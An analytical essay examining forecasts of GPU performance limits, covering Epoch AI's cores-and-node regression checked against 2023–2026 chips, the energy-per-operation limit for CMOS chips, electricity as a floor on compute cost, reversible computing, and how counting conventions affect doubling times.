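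The final model uses only cores and node. Together they explain 95.0 percent of the variation in the logarithm of speed, and all six features explain 96.8 percent. Epoch AI preferred the smaller model partly because of its score on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra variable. The score supports that choice less than it appears to, because only about half of the GPUs had a recorded clock speed and scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Leaving out clock speed was still reasonable for forecasting, since clock speeds had barely risen for years.

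The fitted equation is

**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(node in nm)**

Doubling the number of cores multiplies speed by 2^0.919, or 1.89, while halving the node size multiplies it by only 2^0.397, or 1.32. In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.70 years and the node size halved every 4.76 years. At these rates, the equation implies that speed doubles about every 2.4 years, with four-fifths of the growth coming from added cores.

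The number of cores alone explains 93.6 percent of the variation, and adding the node to the model raises that by less than two percentage points. The node adds so little because smaller transistors matter mainly by making room for more cores, and that gain is already included in the equation's term for cores.

### A real chip in the equation

AMD's MI355X came out in June 2025, on a 3 nm node, with 16,384 of the units that AMD calls stream processors (AMD's equivalent of cores). The logarithm of 16,384 is 4.214 and the logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the equation gives

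**10.07 + 0.919 × 4.214 − 0.397 × 0.477 = 13.75**

and 10^13.75 is about 56 trillion operations per second. The actual figure in AMD's brochure for its datacenter GPUs is 157 trillion, 2.8 times as high.

Part of the miss arises because each of the chip's cores can do two 32-bit calculations at once by packing them side by side, which doubles the peak speed. The remaining factor of 1.4 probably comes largely from the clock, which runs at 2.4 billion cycles per second and does not appear in the equation. The equation does better on an older AMD chip, the MI210, which has 6,656 cores and a rated speed that does not count packed calculations. The equation predicts 18 to 20 trillion operations per second for any node from 7 to 5 nm, compared with the chip's rated 22.6 trillion.

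The equation is therefore a fair summary of GPUs up to about 2022, but "core" does not mean the same thing on every chip. A designer can double the work each core does without changing either of the model's inputs.

### Two kinks and a plateau

Epoch AI treats 0.7 nm as the smallest possible node size because researchers have built a transistor with a channel about that thin. To allow for larger limits, each simulation in the model draws a limit at random from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm, and nearly all the draws fall between 0.7 and 3 nm.

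Once transistors reach their minimum size in the model, designers can still add cores, but only by building each core from fewer transistors, because the total number is fixed. Growth ends when a simulated GPU reaches the minimum number of transistors per core. Epoch AI drew this minimum from a distribution centred at about 1.35 million. That is between the lowest number for any GPU in the data, about 600,000, and the 2.4 million or more in GPUs used for leading AI research.

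In each simulated path, growth therefore slows when transistors stop shrinking (median date 2030) and stops when cores cannot get any simpler (median date 2033). Across 1,000 simulations for the fastest GPUs, the plateau begins between 2027 and 2035 at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI notes that Intel expected chips to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the top of that range, around 2030.

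Raising the size limit from 0.7 to 3 nm has a small direct effect on the plateau, lowering the speed in the equation by a factor of only 1.8. But it also ends shrinking about ten years earlier, because the node takes 4.76 years to halve. Chips would have gained transistors and cores in those years, and losing those gains lowers the plateau more than the drop in speed does.

### Why median GPUs end later and higher

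Epoch AI also ran the model for the median GPU. In that run, the kinks come in 2034 and 2039, and the plateau begins between 2032 and 2044 at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These dates are later than those for the best GPU because a typical GPU uses an older node, so its transistors have further to shrink before they reach the limit.

The higher plateau projected for the median GPU is harder to accept. The best and median GPUs face the same physical limit on transistor size, so they should end at the same speed. The projections differ because the median GPU has been improving faster, doubling in speed every 2.34 years against 2.69 for the best, and Epoch AI extends both trends until the median overtakes the best. Since both projections use the same equation and the same limits on the node, the median GPU can end up three to five times as fast only if it has several times as many cores.

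This exposes a weakness in the model. Its ceiling rises when growth is faster, because the trend, rather than physics, determines how many transistors a chip has when shrinking stops. A true physical ceiling would be the same at any growth rate. Epoch AI agrees that the median result is counterintuitive and considers it an overestimate. Its best guess is that the fastest GPUs have become harder to improve while ordinary ones are still catching up.

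Price-performance data follow a similar pattern, with slower progress among the best-value GPUs than among all GPUs. Among Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, however, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of the best chip in each year grew faster, at 69 percent a year compared with 62 percent for all of them. The slower growth that Epoch AI found among top GPUs may therefore depend on mixing gaming and datacenter products.

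A third version of the model fits separate trends to flat transistors and FinFETs. FinFET nodes had been shrinking faster, so this version reaches the limits earlier. Epoch AI had few FinFET chips in its data and called this result only mild evidence that the limits will come earlier.

### The newest chips

The model can be tested against four years of new products. The test has to use ordinary 32-bit speed without tensor cores, since that is what the model predicts. The figures in the table come from AMD's brochure, AMD's specifications for the MI455X and Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, its 2026 GPU.

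| Chip | Year | Ordinary 32-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 163 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 157 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 130 |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 315 |

All four GPUs are within the model's plateau range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and the MI300X reached it in 2023. The fastest, the MI455X, is almost exactly in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, so a plateau in the lower half is no longer possible, at least for a whole GPU.

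The model seems to have erred more by setting the ceiling too low than by misjudging the growth rate. From the MI300X to the MI455X, AMD's best speed rose 1.9-fold in a little over two and a half years, close to the 2.69-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for top GPUs. If that growth continued from the MI455X until the model's median date of 2033, speed would reach about 1,900 trillion, nearly twice the top of the range.

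But the new chips are larger, and the model assumed that GPUs would stay about the same size. The MI455X spreads its arithmetic over eight pieces of silicon, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X*. Rubin has two, each about as large as a lithography machine can expose at once, according to Nvidia's account of the design. Each piece of Rubin therefore performs about 65 trillion operations per second. Per piece, neither chip has reached the bottom of the range.

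Epoch AI had considered this objection and replied that larger chips were already part of the trend in cores, that a tenfold increase in area would raise speed only by about the square root of ten, and that larger GPUs do not improve speed per dollar. The last reply is the strongest, because two pieces of silicon cost roughly twice as much to make as one, so packaging them together makes a faster GPU but not cheaper computation. The square-root rule is a poor fit because it describes what happens when designers make a single core larger and more complicated. Ten times the area would hold ten times as many cores, as Epoch AI says elsewhere, and its equation then gives an 8.3-fold gain.

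Suppose nevertheless that 1,000 trillion is a true ceiling and that GPU prices stay the same, so that speed and price-performance rise together. The MI455X leaves room for a 3.2-fold gain, or 1.7 doublings. The fast projection would reach the ceiling in 2029, Cotra's in 2030 and the slow one in 2033. The fast and slow dates are about four years apart, compared with 48 years under Cotra's ceiling, so the doubling time matters far less here than whether the ceiling is real.

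Epoch AI's conversion of the plateau to price-performance appears to contain an error. Epoch AI states that GPUs at the plateau would provide 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar over three years. But a chip that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² operations in total, so those figures are per GPU. If a GPU costs $30,000, they correspond to 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Epoch AI's figure for the best GPU available in 2023 was already higher, at 4.2 × 10¹⁸, so the plateau cannot be a ceiling on how much computation AI developers get per dollar.

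### Node names as lengths

The most common complaint about the model is that it treats node names as lengths. Epoch AI knew that the names were "made-up" and checked them against the smallest real dimension of each transistor, either the gate length or the fin width. The node names and the smallest dimensions had shrunk at almost the same rate, so either would have given much the same forecast. Epoch AI also had too few FinFET chips in its data to rely on their real dimensions, and it doubted that the smallest dimension was the better measure, because the narrowest part of a transistor can reach its limit while the other parts keep shrinking.

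That was a reasonable defence of a fit to past data, but the forecast depends on the relationship lasting until the limit, and it won't. Imec's roadmap puts a "0.7 nm" node in about 2033. The model would treat that node's transistors as the smallest possible, although the current-carrying sheets in IBM's "0.7 nm" technology are about 5 nm thick.

The model's date for the end of shrinking is therefore the date when a marketing label reaches a certain number. Real transistors will still have room to shrink at that point, and will have shrunk much less than in the model. If node names were lengths, going from 2 nm to 0.7 nm would fit eight times as many transistors into the same area, but imec expects only 2.4 times the density even at the later "0.5 nm" node. The model thus puts the limit too early and makes progress before it too fast, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.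 Transistor density would have been a better input, since manufacturers publish it for many nodes and it does not depend on the node's name.

### Correlated inputs

GPUs with smaller transistors also tend to have more cores. The correlation between node and core count in Epoch AI's data is −0.64, which makes it hard to separate their contributions with a regression. Epoch AI warns that the fitted numbers "might not reflect the true coefficients" and cautions against reading them as causes. It kept the model to two variables partly because each extra one made the estimates less certain.

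If the equation overstates the effect of cores and understates the effect of transistor size, the errors offset each other for as long as both trends continue, because the two always move together. After 2030, the model holds the node constant while the number of cores rises, which has never happened for long in the data. The whole gain between the two kinks then depends on the coefficient for cores, 0.919. If part of that effect comes from smaller transistors, which also use less energy and so allow higher clock speeds, adding cores alone will achieve less than the model predicts.

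The trend in the number of cores is also noisy. Time explains only 41 percent of the variation in core count, compared with 88 percent for the node. To account for this, Epoch AI fitted several trend lines to the GPUs with the most cores and chose between them at random. This widens the range of projected dates but does not make the coefficient more reliable.

### Tensor cores

For AI, excluding tensor cores matters more than either of these statistical problems. Rubin's ordinary circuits perform 130 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Its tensor cores perform 2,000 trillion in TF32, a format that takes 32-bit numbers but multiplies them with roughly the precision of 16-bit ones. That rate is 15 times as high, and twice the top of Epoch AI's range. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* also lists 400 trillion for Rubin's 32-bit matrix arithmetic,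 three times the rate of its ordinary circuits.

Epoch AI never claimed to forecast tensor cores, and it later covered them in *Trends in machine learning hardware*. But Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that analysts should count tensor cores and ordinary cores together, because designers must divide the chip's area between them. Between the MI300X and the MI355X, for example, AMD moved from a 5 nm to a 3 nm node but cut the number of ordinary cores from 19,456 to 16,384. Ordinary 32-bit speed fell by 4 percent, while 16-bit matrix speed nearly doubled. Someone who looked only at the ordinary cores might have concluded that GPUs had reached a physical limit.

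The same choice has made the model's second limit irrelevant so far. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* describes the layout of the MI455X's arithmetic units, which implies 32,768 ordinary cores. The chip has 320 billion transistors, or almost 10 million per core, about seven times the minimum in a typical simulation. If AMD had used only that minimum, the chip would have about 237,000 cores, and the equation would give it 770 trillion operations per second. AMD could in principle have built something closer to that, but its customers wanted fast matrix arithmetic in short formats.

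### Three-dimensional designs

The model also assumes that transistors stay in one layer. Adding layers would raise the number of cores without making anything smaller. According to the equation, each doubling of the layers would multiply speed by about 1.9, provided the chip could get rid of the heat. Ten layers would raise the plateau more than eightfold.

Epoch AI answers that smaller transistors would remain one of the main sources of progress even in stacked chips. It adds that conventional chips have had decades of investment, so even a better alternative would need a lot of time and money to catch up. It admits limited expertise here and asks readers to treat this part with caution. The investment argument is stronger against optical or quantum computers than against stacking, which uses the same factories and much of the same equipment as conventional chips.

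Sarah Constantin expected stacking and better packaging to increase transistor density at least tenfold by 2030 and perhaps another tenfold in the 2030s. If so, the end of shrinking would barely interrupt the trend. The 2030 date for the first tenfold gain now looks far too early, since even imec's roadmap shows only a 3.2-fold gain by 2038.

Her scenarios also show that a forecast can be pessimistic about when growth ends and still be very optimistic about how fast it goes until then. In the pessimistic one, GPU speed rises a hundredfold from 2022 to 2030 and then stops growing. That requires a doubling every 1.2 years, although she puts the historical doubling time at roughly two years. At two years per doubling, speed would rise only 16-fold by 2030.

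## The energy limit on each operation

Designers can get around a limit on transistor size by using more silicon or stacking it in layers, but every operation still uses energy. Operators have to pay for that energy and remove the heat it produces. Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. The theoretical minimum is far lower, but conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach it.

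### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell might hold either a 0 or a 1, and a circuit resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy (a measure of how many states it could be in) falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat. At absolute temperature T, the minimum heat is

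**E = kT ln 2**

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A bit stored with energy near the Landauer minimum would not last, because random thermal motion can push it over the energy barrier between its two states. The chance of this on any one attempt is roughly exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If the barrier is m times the Landauer minimum, the chance is 2⁻ᵐ, which is one half when m is 1, about one in a thousand when m is 10, and about one in 10³⁰ when m is 100.

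The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If each transistor has one chance to fail per cycle, the chip has about 2 × 10²⁸ chances to fail in five years. Keeping expected failures over that period to about one requires a barrier 94 times the minimum. A chip that can correct some errors could work with a lower barrier, so 10 to 100 times the minimum is a reasonable range for reliable switching.

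A circuit could in principle recover most of this extra energy, but conventional circuits don't. Michael Frank explains in *Introduction to Reversible Computing* that an ordinary logic operation typically turns roughly all of its signal's energy into heat. The practical minimum per operation for a conventional chip is therefore the energy of a reliable signal.

Cooling the chip saves less energy than the formula suggests. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that switches using an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows, but at −269°C. The Landauer minimum is about 72 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would need about 71 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the gain, and real refrigerators need more.

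### The energy of switching transistors

The most detailed estimate of the limit for conventional chips comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

**energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²**

Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches per operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire charged per switch, and V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues give each input a range:

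| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for Q is about 10 to 350 times the Landauer minimum. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 35,000 times the minimum.

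To estimate N, Ho and colleagues started from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. Its 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders need 368 transistors. They rounded this down to 300 because designing a circuit as a whole can often save a few transistors. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a practical chip switch in any cycle, which gives the lower figure of 30. The upper figure assumes that every transistor switches and that control circuits multiply the number by ten.

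The estimate of a tenfold overhead is consistent with the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 49,000 per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier should need.

With these inputs, transistor switching alone would allow between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule.

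### The energy of charging wires

Wires matter because their capacitance per metre hardly falls as chips shrink. It has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads since at least 2007, according to the industry roadmaps that Ho and colleagues checked. Better insulation between the wires could reduce it about fourfold at most. Wider spacing would also reduce it but would make the wires longer. The lower end of the range, a tenfold improvement, is therefore very optimistic.

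Wire length depends on how small transistors can get. Ho and colleagues used the H100's power to estimate that each switch charges about 240 nm of wire, or five times the gate spacing. They then projected future wire lengths by multiplying two estimates of transistor dimensions, 2.5 and 38 nm, by five.

Voltage has the largest effect of the three because the formula squares it. Going from 0.6 to 0.1 volts cuts wire energy by a factor of 36. In theory, CMOS logic can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Circuit studies found the lowest total energy at around 0.2 volts. MIT's *Ultra-Dynamic Voltage Scaling Test Chip* describes 32-bit adders that work at anything from 1.2 volts to below 0.2. Lowering the voltage makes circuits slower, however, because it leaves less current to charge the wires. Another estimate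 that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts for this reason.

The published range for wire energy does not match these inputs. With every input at its lowest value, the wires use

**(2 × 10⁻¹¹) × (12.5 × 10⁻⁹) × 30 × 0.1² = 7.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules**

per operation, which allows 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. With every input at its highest, they use

**(2 × 10⁻¹⁰) × (190 × 10⁻⁹) × 3,000 × 0.6² = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules**

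which allows 2.4 × 10¹³. The paper prints 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, so its upper bound is ten times too low and its lower bound is also somewhat too low.

The error probably did not affect the main result. When Ho and colleagues discuss leakage, they use about 10¹⁹ for the most optimistic wire estimate, which agrees with the corrected bound. Drawing the inputs independently from the ranges in the table also gives a central estimate of about 5 to 7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for transistors and wires together. That is close to the published 4.7 × 10¹⁵, which allows for possible correlations between the inputs.

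### Why the estimate leaves out leakage

Ho and colleagues had reason to take leakage seriously, because some older transistors leak about 10 billionths of an ampere each. At 0.65 volts, 80 billion such transistors would waste 520 watts, most of the H100's rated 700 watts.

FinFETs can leak far less. Ho and colleagues cite one design whose leakage would total only about 0.01 watts for the whole chip, and estimate that future transistors could reduce this to between 4 and 24 millionths of a watt. A chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second at 10¹⁶ operations per joule would use 0.01 watts on switching and wires. Ho and colleagues left leakage out because, with those future transistors, it would be hundreds or thousands of times smaller than this.

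Ho and colleagues neglect leakage, which is reasonable at ordinary voltages but doubtful at the lowest voltages they consider. The FinFET they cite was designed for ultra-low-power devices, and faster transistors leak more. Even an ideal transistor at room temperature needs 60 millivolts of gate voltage to change its current tenfold. With a supply of 0.1 volts, a transistor that is on can therefore carry at most 46 times the current of one that is off. Most transistors are idle at any moment, so leakage would then use a substantial share of the energy. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires the voltage to stay "sufficiently high", and list a proper treatment of low-voltage leakage as further work.

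### A limit about 200 times above the H100

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges by drawing thousands of random values for the inputs, treating every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so the 4-bit limit has to be converted to 16-bit operations for comparison. The number of gates in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should use 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

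The model's largest omission is probably memory. It includes only the wires inside an arithmetic unit, but chips also have to fetch numbers from elsewhere. According to Ho and colleagues, reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. At the estimated limit, a 4-bit operation would take 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, so fetching a single 4-bit number would use as much energy as about 94,000 operations. AI programs reuse the numbers they fetch, but rarely that many times. Unless memory access also improves enormously, whole systems will fall well short of the limit for arithmetic.

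I would therefore treat 207 as an optimistic central estimate for conventional chips. The factor-of-five spread covers uncertainty about the inputs but not the energy use that the model leaves out.

### When efficiency would stop improving

A 207-fold gain is 7.7 doublings, and how long that takes depends on which efficiency trend continues. Koomey's law, the energy counterpart of Moore's law, originally described a doubling in operations per joule every 1.5 years. Ho and colleagues cite later work that puts the doubling time at 2.7 years since 2000, and a separate study that found the same rate for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a doubling time of two years for leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement at roughly 40 percent a year in 2026.

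The table starts from the H100's release in 2022 and assumes constant growth.

| Headroom above the H100 | Doublings | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 5.4 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 207-fold | 7.7 | 2037 | 2043 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 2042 | 2049 |

The central estimates are that computing reaches the limit about 15 years after the H100 on the faster trend and 21 years after it on the slower one. Moving the limit by one standard deviation adds or removes 2.3 doublings, which shifts those dates by about five and six years respectively. Uncertainty about the limit therefore matters about as much as the choice between these two trends.

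### How much headroom the 2026 chips have used

Nvidia says its Rubin chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second without sparsity. AgentWiki, an unofficial source, lists its power as 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. These figures give 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule, which is only 1.2 to 1.6 times the H100's figure and no better than the 2.1 × 10¹² that Rahman reported in 2024 for MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. If the two-year trend had held for 16-bit operations, Rubin would have been four times as efficient as the H100.

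Nvidia has focused more on shorter number formats. The H100 runs 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed, while Rubin runs it at more than four times its 16-bit speed. The power figures in the table come from AgentWiki, and the energy limit is scaled with the square of the number of bits.

| Format | Estimated limit (operations per joule) | H100 | Rubin | Improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
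| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 130- to 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7.6–9.7 × 10¹² | 120- to 155-fold |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | None | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ | 240- to 310-fold |

At 8 bits, efficiency rose 2.7- to 3.4-fold in four years, doubling every 2.3 to 2.8 years. This is close to the long-run trend, so the 16-bit result seems to reflect a choice about chip area more than a stall in efficiency. Rubin is still 7 to 8 doublings short of the limit, depending on the format. If each doubling takes two years, efficiency would reach the limit between about 2040 and 2043. If each takes 2.7 years, it would do so between 2045 and 2048.

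Better manufacturing alone won't keep up this pace. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's nanostack technology is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than the 2 nm chip IBM announced five years earlier. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 6.5 years at best, so most of the gain would have to come from chip design, lower voltages and shorter number formats.

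Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs on a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. At 16 bits, the whole site would perform 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule, almost as many as the chip alone. But Epoch AI estimates that a facility needs about 2.5 times the rated power of its chips, so 100 megawatts would support only about 17,000 to 22,000 Rubins. Nvidia must be assuming either unusually low overheads or chips that draw less than their rated power. In the second case, the chips may not all be able to run at peak speed at the same time.

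### Electricity as a floor on the cost of computing

The energy limit also restricts how cheap computation can get. Ho and colleagues use the example of an H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2023. Running it at 700 watts for five years takes about 30,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

At peak speed, the chip performs 1.6 × 10²³ 16-bit operations over those five years, or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ for each dollar spent on the chip and its electricity. If H100s were free, a dollar would buy 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough for 5.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. Free chips would therefore make computation about 11 times cheaper, and only better efficiency or cheaper electricity could lower the cost further.

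At the estimated efficiency limit, a dollar of electricity would pay for about 10²² 16-bit operations. That is roughly 2,200 times what a dollar buys with an H100, or 11.1 doublings. Starting from 2023, total operations per dollar would reach this limit in about 2042 if they doubled every 1.7 years, 2051 if every 2.5 years, and 2069 if every 4.1 years. These are the earliest possible dates, since chips would have to cost nothing by then.

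This ceiling is much lower than Cotra's millionfold one, even allowing for progress between 2020 and 2023. It is also less firm than a physical constant, since halving the price of electricity would double it and counting 4-bit operations would raise it 16-fold. But anyone forecasting that computation will become a million times cheaper has to explain where the energy savings would come from, because cheaper chips alone cannot provide them.

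Electricity is already a larger share of the cost than in Ho and colleagues' example, which counts only the chip's power. With Epoch AI's figure for overhead, five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $7,700, a quarter of the chip's price. Epoch AI's price-performance figure for hardware at the end of 2025 works out to 8.75 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit operations per second per dollar. If those chips were as efficient as Rubin, five years of electricity would add about 24 cents to each dollar of hardware using Nvidia's site figures, or 43 to 55 cents using Epoch AI's overhead.

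Electricity's share of the cost of computing should rise slowly if current trends continue. Epoch AI finds that hardware performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year and energy efficiency about 40 percent. The cost of electricity relative to chips therefore rises about 6 percent a year, doubling every 11 years. The energy limit is mainly a problem for forecasts of fast doubling, because in a slow scenario, where chip prices fall more slowly than energy use, electricity's share falls until efficiency reaches its limit.

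The energy limit still allows very large training runs. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's entire energy supply, used as efficiently as the limit allows, would power about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations, which they put at roughly 10 billion times the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that energy would cost about $14 trillion, so money would run out well before a training run reached the physical limit.

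### How reversible computing avoids the limit

Landauer's principle applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate destroys information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. A reversible version keeps both inputs and flips a third bit when both are 1. Applying the same operation again restores the original state. A computer built from such gates can calculate an answer, copy it, and then run the steps backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Only the stored answers eventually need erasing.

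Reversible logic saves little energy unless the circuit also changes how it charges its wires. When a switch connects a capacitor to a fixed supply, the sudden current wastes ½CV² as heat, and discharging the capacitor to ground wastes the same again. Making the switch a better conductor doesn't help. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss on charging is roughly

**(RC / t) × CV²**

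where R is the resistance of the circuit. The circuit then returns the remaining energy to the supply as the voltage falls. Engineers call this adiabatic charging. If the rise and the fall each take ten times RC, the total loss is about a fifth of what a conventional circuit wastes. Taking ten times longer cuts the loss tenfold again.

Saving energy this way requires running the chip more slowly, which raises the hardware cost of each operation. Suppose electricity costs half as much as the chips over their lifetime. Running an adiabatic chip at half speed would double the hardware cost per operation from 1 to 2 and halve the electricity cost from 0.5 to 0.25, so the total would rise from 1.5 to 2.25. If the chips cost the same to make, slowing them down is worthwhile only once electricity costs more than the hardware, or when buyers can't get more power or remove more heat. Reversible computing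 could therefore raise the ceiling if chips were very cheap, but it is much less useful to a buyer whose main expense is the chip.

### What engineers have built

In December 2025, Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh reported a working adiabatic chip for a small neural network in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*. Its 16 artificial neurons sort black-and-white images of arrows, 8 pixels by 8, into four directions. The chip was right more than 95 percent of the time and used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design.

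The chip shows that slow charging works in real hardware, but it is much slower and less flexible than a GPU. It runs at 1 million cycles a second, about 1,800 times slower than an H100, and is made on a 130 nm process that was new in the early 2000s. Its connections are fixed, so it can run only one network. The energy measurements also focus on the supply that drives the neurons' capacitors, while some other circuits draw power conventionally.

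Vaire, a start-up in London, is trying to build something closer to a commercial processor. Its test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that passes energy back and forth. In an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Kahn (2025) had reported in May that Vaire expected its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations.

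The energy saving seems to depend on the circuit. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives improvement factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors (a 44 percent saving) and 1.41 for an adder (29 percent). The adder is the better guide to useful computation, and its gain equals about one year of ordinary progress at 40 percent a year. eeNews Europe reports that Vaire deliberately kept the logic on this 22 nm chip simple and unoptimised, and is concentrating on competitive logic in its second design.

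Speed is less of an obstacle for Ice River than for the Edinburgh chip, since Ice River handles data at 500 million cycles a second and Vaire is aiming for a billion. Cost is harder to overcome. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that designers can make up for lower speed by packing cooler chips more closely, but that this makes them more expensive. He expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream.

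Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip in 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples. The same article cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones. That would be 12 doublings, more than the remaining headroom for CMOS, but the adder has achieved half a doubling. The articles Vaire listed on its website up to September 2026 included no results from a second chip.

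## Counting or leaving out gains that do not come from smaller transistors

Two people can agree about every technology in a forecast and still report very different doubling times, because one counts gains that the other leaves out. For example, Cotra's 2020 report, as summarised in *Transformative AI and Compute*, estimated that price-performance could rise about 144-fold in roughly 20 years. She attributed a factor of 3 to more efficient transistors and a factor of 6 to designing chips for deep learning, the kind of AI behind current models.

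The other three gains are economic, and each gives a factor of 2. Chip companies would spread research costs over designs that stay on sale for longer. Buyers would spread the purchase price over more years of use. The third gain would come from larger production runs, further specialisation and finer tuning.

| What the forecaster counts | Gain over 20 years | Doublings | Doubling time (years) |
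|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 144-fold | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Transistors and chip design | 18-fold | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Transistors alone | 3-fold | 1.6 | 12.6 |

The threefold gain from transistors still looks plausible, since Imec expects logic density to rise 3.2-fold by 2038. But the cost of a transistor stopped falling more than a decade ago, so buyers may not get the full gain.

The 144-fold total includes a factor of two from using each chip for twice as long. That doubles the operations a buyer eventually gets from the chip but doesn't change how much speed a dollar buys, so it isn't strictly a gain in price-performance. Without it, the total is 72-fold, or a doubling every 3.2 years, which just counts as a slow scenario.

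Some of the gains are also hard to achieve at the same time. *Transformative AI and Compute* predicts that hardware will get better first, while designers still have improvements to make, and cheaper later, once designs settle down. A company can't spread its research costs over ten years if it replaces the design every two. If only one of these two gains happens within the 20 years, the total is 18-fold or 24-fold, depending on which one, and the doubling time is 4.8 or 4.4 years.

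### How much design has contributed so far

Nvidia's P100 of 2016 performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its H100 of 2022 performs about 990 trillion, or 52 times as many. The H100 has 5.2 times as many transistors (80 billion, up from 15.3 billion), partly because the chip is a third larger, and its clock is about 1.4 times as fast. More transistors and a faster clock explain roughly a sevenfold gain, which leaves a factor of about seven for better design.

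The H100 can also work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles its speed again and brings the total speedup to about a hundredfold, or 6.7 doublings. Transistors and the clock accounted for 2.9 of these doublings, design for 2.8 and the shorter number format for 1. A forecast based on transistors would leave out more than half of these doublings.

### Shorter number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that sets its precision. The size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length, so halving the bits can more than double the speed. Rubin's 4-bit speed is nearly nine times its 16-bit speed, partly because Nvidia also gave the shorter formats more of the chip. Neural networks still work at lower precision because each result is a sum of many products, and the rounding errors partly cancel.

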